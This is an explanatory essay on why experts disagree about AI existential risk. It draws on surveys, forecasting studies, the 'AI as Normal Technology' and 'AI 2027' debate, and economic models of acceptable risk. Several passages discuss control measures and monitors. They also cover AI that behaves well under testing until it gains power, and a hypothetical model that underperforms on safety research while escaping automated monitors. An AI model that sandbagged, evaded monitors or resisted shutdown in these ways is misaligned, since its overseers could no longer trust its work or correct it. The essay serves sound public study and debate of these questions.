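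In six of the optimistic arguments in the pairs, five guests described a benefit of advanced AI, which was protecting humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. This contradicts the view that destruction is more likely, but the disagreement is still about the chance of survival. The weaker claim that AI could prevent a pandemic is compatible with the claim that AI could kill everyone.

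Some guests in the same study seem to hold mixed views. The 40 pairs that the researchers removed came from guests who had drawn both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, though some of them may have changed their minds between episodes. A single conclusion could also cover up to three topics, with a separate attitude for each. Of the 1,047 conclusions with more than one topic, 174, or about one in six, combined different attitudes. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine said that current dangers come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

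Pairs on other topics contradicted each other much less often, 37 percent of the time for jobs and 26 percent for human relationships. The 82 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because Koçak and colleagues designed the first test to miss as few disagreements as possible.

### Could the study have missed disagreements about values?

People often don't state their values because they think them too obvious to mention. In these interviews, 42.5 percent of the value premises were implicit, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. Anyone who analyzed only what people said would miss many of these premises and might mistake silence for agreement.

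Koçak and colleagues answer that they used models to restore the missing premises and did find disagreements about values where one would expect them. In the debate about AI and human relationships, about 30 percent of the root disagreements were about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion, argued that it measurably reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he preferred people to have relationships with one another. All the clashes between them were about values. This suggests that the method can detect such disagreements, although the comparison rests on only 65 conclusions. A separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that their disagreement about existential risk was mostly not moral.

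A harder problem is that the study compares beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and values may matter more when people decide whether to accept the danger. Suppose two guests both put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, but only one would take that risk to get new medicines. The models would probably label both estimates pessimistic and so never pair them. The figure of 11.1 percent is therefore good evidence that values play a small part in disputes about the size of the risk, but weak evidence about their part in disputes over how much risk is worth taking.

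The guests are also an unusual group. One host chose them all, most know a good deal about technology, and none had to vote on a law or risk their own money on a forecast. A group of politicians or parents might have disagreed about different things.

Another weakness is that the analysis relies on language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, from 30 summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later steps, in which the models classified conclusions as conflicting and disagreements as roots. Two models did each step separately, and a third made the final decision. On existential risk, the first two found the same clash about 74 percent of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same type in 85 percent of cases. Errors on this scale could easily move the share of roots that concern values by a few points, but they are less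 likely to explain why nearly six times as many roots concern causes or forecasts.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts directly about control and found a similar divide. The 111 respondents had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in the field. Two thirds were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

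Thirty-five percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", 37 percent thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 43 percent thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. These three beliefs tended to go together, and Field calls the cluster the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Fifty-one percent thought that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. This belief tended to go with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and Field calls this opposing cluster the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

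The two clusters are groups of beliefs, and many people fit neither exactly. Seventy-seven percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

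Beliefs about control were strongly linked to how fast people wanted AI to advance. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AI off an average score of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. (Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at science and engineering, a higher standard than the usual one.) This fits the idea that people oppose fast progress because they fear losing control. But wanting the benefits badly may also make it easier to believe that AI can be turned off, much as students who read about nuclear power's safety came to think it more useful.

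Field also asked respondents how well they knew technical terms from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, although it is one of the main reasons for thinking that an AI system might resist being turned off. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, only 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about the danger may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

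That may be true of some sceptics, but the correlation does not show who is right. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who worry about AI wrote most of that literature. Similarly, someone who knows many astrological terms is more likely than average to believe in astrology. A sceptic could reverse Field's argument, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Some of the correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

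The survey included an experiment that could have supported the explanation that sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, such as a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. The readings had no clear effect on respondents' beliefs. If most sceptics were unfamiliar with the arguments, Russell's summary might have changed some of their minds. But people can learn only a little from a few minutes of reading, and only 87 people got past this stage of the survey.

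The sample has other problems. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10 percent answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the work. The 35 percent figure still shows that experts disagree about the off switch, but it is a poor estimate of how many of them think it would work.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

In April 2025 two groups published detailed visions of the future that differ over control. One is "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. As Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes it, AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading American company races ahead with misaligned systems, which eventually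 kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down to make its systems safer, and great prosperity follows. The technology is very similar in both endings, and the main difference is whether people align it in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the other vision in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should keep control of it as a tool. They call those two technologies normal as well, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

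Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable without limit. They divide the danger into two steps. Greater capability might give AI systems more power, and enough power might lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to align AI systems, hoping that powerful ones will be harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment is reliable, and want to keep even very capable systems from gaining much power.

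Narayanan and Kapoor borrow many of their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what it needs for its task, so a program that schedules hospital appointments should not be able to move money. Circuit breakers can stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation and the person would soon approve everything without looking.

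Narayanan and Kapoor also think markets often reward control. Waymo, which introduced its self-driving cars cautiously, did better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence. This example helps answer the worry that competition always favours reckless companies, though they admit that markets have failed to reward control in social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product.

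"AI as Normal Technology" considers a catastrophe from misalignment highly speculative, and explains why with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. It would never be in a position to turn the whole world into paperclips, because organisations give a machine serious responsibilities only after it has handled smaller ones well.

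This works against a system that is too literal or too limited to hide its faults, but less well against one that understands it is being tested and behaves until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, and better AI also helps them detect deception. AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. If a system is much more capable than everyone guarding it, they may not know which precautions it has already found a way around.

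This factual disagreement leads to opposite policies, even among people who want the same things. If superintelligence is likely to escape control, it makes sense to let very few organisations build it and watch them closely. If AI is a normal technology, that policy would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a greater danger. They would rather make powerful AI widely available and strengthen society's defences. In May 2026 they extended this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which recommends making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies may release.

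### What the two groups agreed on

The two groups turned out to agree about more than their titles suggest. In July 2025 several of the authors attended a two-day workshop to find strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they failed. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, then listed eleven points of agreement, several of which concern control:

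- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- Current AI systems should not have independent control of critical things such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them.
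- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good and will bring many immediate benefits. Kokotajlo and his co-authors signed that statement even though they take the risk of extinction seriously, and the warning that AI systems may be misaligned without anyone noticing was signed by Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider a catastrophe from misalignment speculative.

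The main remaining disagreement was about systems far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment is helpful but that people can manage AI with other kinds of control. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They therefore regard alignment as essential for what the article calls "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if companies developed and deployed such AI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology and their view would have failed. Part of the disagreement about control is therefore about how capable AI will become, and how soon.

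It is unclear how much evidence could help settle the dispute. Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because research can test claims about causes and forecasts can be checked against later events. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that evidence would settle the differences between the two worldviews, and they warned that each camp was becoming entrenched. By the time of the joint article, they were working with the "AI 2027" team on measurements that could show early which future is coming. These hopeful and doubtful views of evidence may be compatible if some parts of the worldviews can be tested and others, such as how much to trust an argument about machines that do not yet exist, cannot.

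### How both sides could read the same result

Both sides could use the same finding about a present-day model as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, and a hypothetical case illustrates how people might argue about it.

Suppose a company gives a model two equally hard sets of coding tasks, and describes one as safety research and the other as ordinary product work. The model does worse on the safety tasks, and its output doesn't mention this. The company's automated monitors miss the difference. An employee notices it, but nobody can find the cause.

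An optimist about control could point out that someone noticed the problem and no disaster followed, so the company can work on it like any other engineering fault. A pessimist could reply that the model got past the system meant to catch it, and that developers who cannot explain a fault in today's models are unlikely to prevent a worse one in a superintelligence.

Such a result would be harder to reconcile with the stronger belief that AI systems are tools without goals or drives of their own. A calculator adds equally well whatever the sums are for, but the model's behaviour would seem to depend on something other than what its users asked for, even if it were neither conscious nor dangerous. Someone who trusts in control could still accept the result, because the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend do not require an AI system to have no goals. It would be more difficult to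 accept for those who think control is unnecessary because AI systems have no goals.

People can still supervise the model in this example. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with "AI 2027" mainly about systems that surpass their supervisors at nearly everything. Tests may also become less informative as models improve. If a model can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in a test could come from a safe system or from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. To distinguish them, researchers would need tests that the model cannot recognise, or a reliable way to read its goals from its internal workings.

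## Is the dispute about how soon?

Two people can agree that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and still disagree about the danger this century, if one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2300. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions about superintelligence usually combine a claim about the direction AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. A sceptic can accept the claim about direction but reject the one about speed and scale. Differences over timing explain a good part of the gap between optimists' and pessimists' forecasts, but they leave a lot of it unexplained.

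### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes the project.

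The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on relevant subjects. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Many people in that movement worry about AI. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

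The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also searched for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100.

Few participants changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said their revisions had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably does not explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's case well.

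### The same harm in different centuries

The two groups were much closer on some questions than on others.

| Question | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

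The concerned group's probability of catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its probability of severe harm over a thousand years was only a third higher than theirs. Because the two forecasts cover different outcomes, the smaller gap doesn't show that both sides expect the same disaster and disagree only about its date.

That conclusion goes too far, because "severe harm" in the longer question included not only extinction but also milder harms, namely a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. A sceptic could give these outcomes a combined probability of 30 percent and still think extinction very unlikely in any century.

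The longer period does not fully explain the sceptics' 30 percent. If that figure came from a constant yearly risk, the risk would be about 0.036 percent a year and would add up to about 2.7 percent by 2100, more than 20 times their forecast of an existential catastrophe by that date. The sceptics must therefore expect the danger to grow after 2100, or expect most of the harm to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

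The dates in the last row also need context. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Both groups thought such AI would very probably exist by 2100, but the sceptics expected humans to remain the main force in the world for centuries afterwards. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

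So the sceptics thought that clever machines would take a very long time to gain power, if they ever did, but not that the machines themselves were far away. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit what AI systems are able to do even as the systems become more capable. Anyone who trusts such limits will give a late date for AI taking over, so a disagreement about whether people can control AI can look like one about timing.

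The institute also found disagreements that have little to do with timing. The groups differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond to the danger.

### Why the answers in 2030 may not settle it

On average, resolving one of the best cruxes the participants found would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents. This average weights each possible answer by how likely it is, so a surprising answer could move people further.

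One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would change their forecasts. The concerned participants would worry less if AI progressed for years without one.

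The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An experiment that reassured one group might therefore not change the other's view. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were both weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

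The institute suspects that the groups also started with different assumptions about how the world changes. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow, while the concerned participants thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

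Readers of the institute's summary argued about what this meant. One observed that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which naturally takes several steps. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weaker than its supporters think. The reply is strong, but it depends on how well those forecasters predict AI in particular.

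### What if progress suddenly sped up?

If people disagreed only about dates, those who imagined the same fast progress should make similar forecasts about what would follow. METR tested roughly this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

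Both groups then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. Such evidence could therefore settle most of their disagreement about speed.

Assuming faster progress did not settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about consequences. Survey respondents estimated the chance of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters gave each event less than a 0.5 percent chance, and the experts gave each more than 18 percent. When asked to assume that progress was three or even ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. Such increases can widen the gap between two estimates. If one person goes from 0.4 to 0.8 percent and another from 20 to 40 percent, the gap grows from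 about 20 percentage points to about 39.

This is the best evidence that the dispute isn't only about timing, but it comes from 18 people who sometimes disagreed with their own group by several orders of magnitude, and none of the events was extinction. The two groups may also have pictured different things. Most of the experts took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

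### Who was right about the speed of progress?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events related to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on those questions with what happened.

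Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

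Expecting fast progress helped forecasters on the AI questions but hurt them on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

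A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. This gives some support to the sceptics' starting assumption, but not on AI, the subject most important to their case.

The tournament also tested whether people's short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Correct forecasts about mathematics contests are some reason to trust a person's dates for AI, but so far they are very little reason to trust that person's probability of extinction.

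### Forecasts and measurements in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel of AI experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

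The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The superforecasters had predicted too little progress in the 2022 tournament, but as a group they were no longer more conservative than the experts.

The panel answered in April and May, and new evidence about speed has appeared since then. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At the old rate, Anthropic's progress in that one year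 would have taken about two. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

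Other data mostly support this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure.

If AGI were 24 years away at the old pace, doubling that pace would bring it forward by 12 years, from 2050 to 2038. This is only an illustration, because the panel may already have allowed for some acceleration, and nobody knows whether the faster pace will last or spread to every kind of work.

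Faster progress also does not necessarily mean greater immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

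The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the autumn of 2026 about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

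Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel concedes that AI systems have shown little ability to come up with deep new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A system could make a lot of progress there by running nonstop and trying thousands of combinations of known ideas. Once AI systems can do the research, they can build better AI researchers, and several years of progress might happen in one.

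Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the last step. For progress to explode in this way, better software would have to keep producing still better software through many rounds, on a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. He thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published two weeks after his essay, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", put the chance of an explosion by then above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

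Patel presented dates as a major reason the two men disagreed, and they did favor different policies. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control within a few years unless companies slow down substantially. Both thought that 20 and 50 percent were not very far apart, and that a serious plan was needed in either case. They also disagreed about how well AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

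That second disagreement could easily matter more. Suppose, to use two invented numbers, that Erdil thought an explosion would lead to catastrophe 5 percent of the time and Kokotajlo 80 percent. They would then put the chance of catastrophe from an explosion before 2029 at 1 percent and 40 percent, respectively. If Erdil adopted Kokotajlo's 50 percent chance of an explosion, his estimate would rise only to 2.5 percent. If he instead adopted Kokotajlo's 80 percent chance that an explosion leads to catastrophe, it would rise to 16 percent.

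### What a date changes

People who agree about how dangerous a technology is can still reach different verdicts if they expect it at different times. Suppose two people both think that a superintelligence built with today's methods would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but one expects companies to be able to build it in 2030 and the other in 2080. The first person has to decide almost at once whether to stop development, with the risk still at 10 percent. The second expects researchers to have fifty years to study weaker systems and improve the methods. If she thinks this work has a two in three chance of removing the danger, she puts the eventual risk at about 3 percent and doesn't need to decide today.

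Benefits depend on dates too. An Alzheimer's cure in 2030 could save someone who is 60 in 2026, but one in 2080, when she would be 114, almost certainly could not. Early superintelligence therefore offers more to people alive now but leaves less time to make it safe. A person who starts to expect it sooner has new reasons both to welcome AI and to fear it, and their overall view depends on how they weigh the gains against the risk.

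A mistake about timing can do harm in either direction. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and that the "window for action may close". If they are right about the timing and governments wait for more proof, it may come too late to act on. But rules written for the models of 2026 might fit those of 2045 badly, and a pause twenty years too early would use up public patience when there was less to learn from it.

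A slow arrival also does not make a dangerous system safe. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith explains that he has come to doubt that the safety debate should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near. A system that takes thirty years to become uncontrollable is still uncontrollable at the end, unless people use that time well.

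### Are sceptics more worried now?

No study seems to have measured whether shorter timelines have made sceptics more afraid of catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel who answered the same question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart. On Nate Silver's scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, the superforecasters' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. But a high score can mean either a very good or a very bad outcome, and most of the superforecasters still expected AI to be good for the United States.

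Earlier results suggest that any increase in worry would be modest. The sceptics of 2023 said that progress in many capabilities would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe, and the superforecasters in METR's pilot survey gave low estimates of disaster even when they assumed very fast progress. But people sometimes mispredict their own reactions, and imagining a threefold acceleration may affect them less than living through one.

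The institute could find out by asking the 22 participants from 2023 the same questions again. If the sceptics have moved their date for AI displacing humans from 2450 to, say, 2060 and raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.12 percent to about 10 percent, most of the disagreement was about timing. If they have moved the date but kept the risk near 0.12 percent, they must have had some other reason to think people would survive.

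## How large a risk would the benefits justify?

Suppose the optimists are right about growth and the pessimists are right that AI might kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should then accept. For a one-off gamble, his limits on the chance of everyone dying range from 1.9 to 95 percent, depending mainly on how much people value extra wealth once they are already rich and whether AI would also help them live longer.

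### What extra wealth is worth

In Jones's models, the utility of a person's life depends on consumption, the goods and services they use in a year. Extra consumption adds less utility the more a person already consumes. Jones (2025) illustrates these diminishing returns in a set of slides with the remark that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

The parameter gamma (γ) measures how quickly the returns diminish. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. Economists also call gamma the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because people with a high gamma turn down many gambles over money. Buchak defends a different kind of caution, which concerns how people weigh probabilities, not how much they value what they might win.

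Jones uses a standard formula for utility:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is any other number

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and log is the natural logarithm. Death has a utility of zero, so the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead.

Jones bases ū on the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. A 40-year-old may have 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the $40,000 the average American consumes annually. At today's consumption level, where c = 1, a small increase in consumption adds an equal amount of utility, so a year of life has a utility of 6. This requires ū to be 6 when gamma is 1, 7 when gamma is 2, and 6.5 when gamma is 3.

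### An illustration: ten times richer

A simplified example, which is not one of Jones's own results, shows what gamma does. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer at once and forever, but with a one-off chance p of killing everyone first. Without AI, consumption would stay where it is. The gamble breaks even when

(1 − p) × u(10) = u(1) = 6, so p = 1 − 6/u(10).

- **Gamma 1:** u(10) = 6 + log 10 = 8.30, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.30, or 28 percent.
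- **Gamma 2:** u(10) = 7 − 1/10 = 6.90, which gives 13 percent.
- **Gamma 3:** u(10) = 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495, which gives 7.6 percent.

This is the general break-even formula, G/(G + L), where the gain G is the utility of extra wealth and the loss L is the utility of life at today's standard.

Making people richer still would hardly change the last figure. The reason is how much utility each doubling of consumption adds.

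| Consumption rises | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| From 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| From 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| From 8 to infinity | No limit | 0.125 | 0.008 |

If gamma is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and all of them together add 0.5. Utility can therefore never exceed 6.5, and the acceptable risk can never exceed 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent, however rich people become. If gamma is 2, the ceiling is 14.3 percent. If gamma is 1, there is no ceiling because every doubling adds the same amount, so people should accept a 50 percent risk of extinction if AI would otherwise make them about 400 times richer.

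### When to switch AI off

In Jones's first model, an imaginary planner who wants the best for everybody chooses how many years to run AI. Each year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Growth stops when the planner switches AI off. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at the start.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it adds is worth more than the expected loss of life. At first, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent risk of death is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent the planner gains from AI. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer and have more to lose. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and the planner stops using AI.

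How soon that happens depends on gamma. If gamma is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. If gamma is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when they are 57 percent richer.

| Gamma | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
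| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones was surprised that a one in three chance of killing everyone could be acceptable, as he said in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* The result is fragile, because doubling the yearly risk to 2 percent cuts the acceptable total from 33 percent to zero. At 2 percent, the first year brings a loss of 12 percent and a gain of only 10, so the planner never switches AI on, whatever gamma is. Jones says he made up both yearly figures.

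### Longer lives

In the second model, the planner decides once, at the start, whether to adopt AI permanently. The risk of extinction is a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. These are the highest risks the planner should accept:

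| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth would justify less risk than the illustration's ceilings of 14.3 percent (for a gamma of 2) and 7.7 percent (for a gamma of 3), because people would grow richer without AI. Accounting for this ordinary growth halves the first ceiling and cuts the second by two thirds.

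Halving the death rate has a far larger effect than infinite wealth, raising the limit on acceptable risk about sixfold for a gamma of 2 and fourteenfold for a gamma of 3. Extinction takes away years of life and a cure for cancer gives them back, so the planner can compare the two directly (in the slides' words, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."). It therefore matters much less that rich people gain little from more consumption.

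A short calculation reproduces most of the effect. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the 1 percent death rate brings the total to 2 percent. At that rate, all future years of life count as 1/0.02 = 50 years. If the death rate falls to 0.5 percent, they count as 1/0.015 = 67 years. Someone who cared only about length of life should accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, to get the lower death rate. Extra wealth adds only a few percentage points when gamma is 2 or 3. Amodei hopes for a lifespan of 150 years, and by the same method, a rise in life expectancy from 100 to 150 years would justify a risk of about 17 percent.

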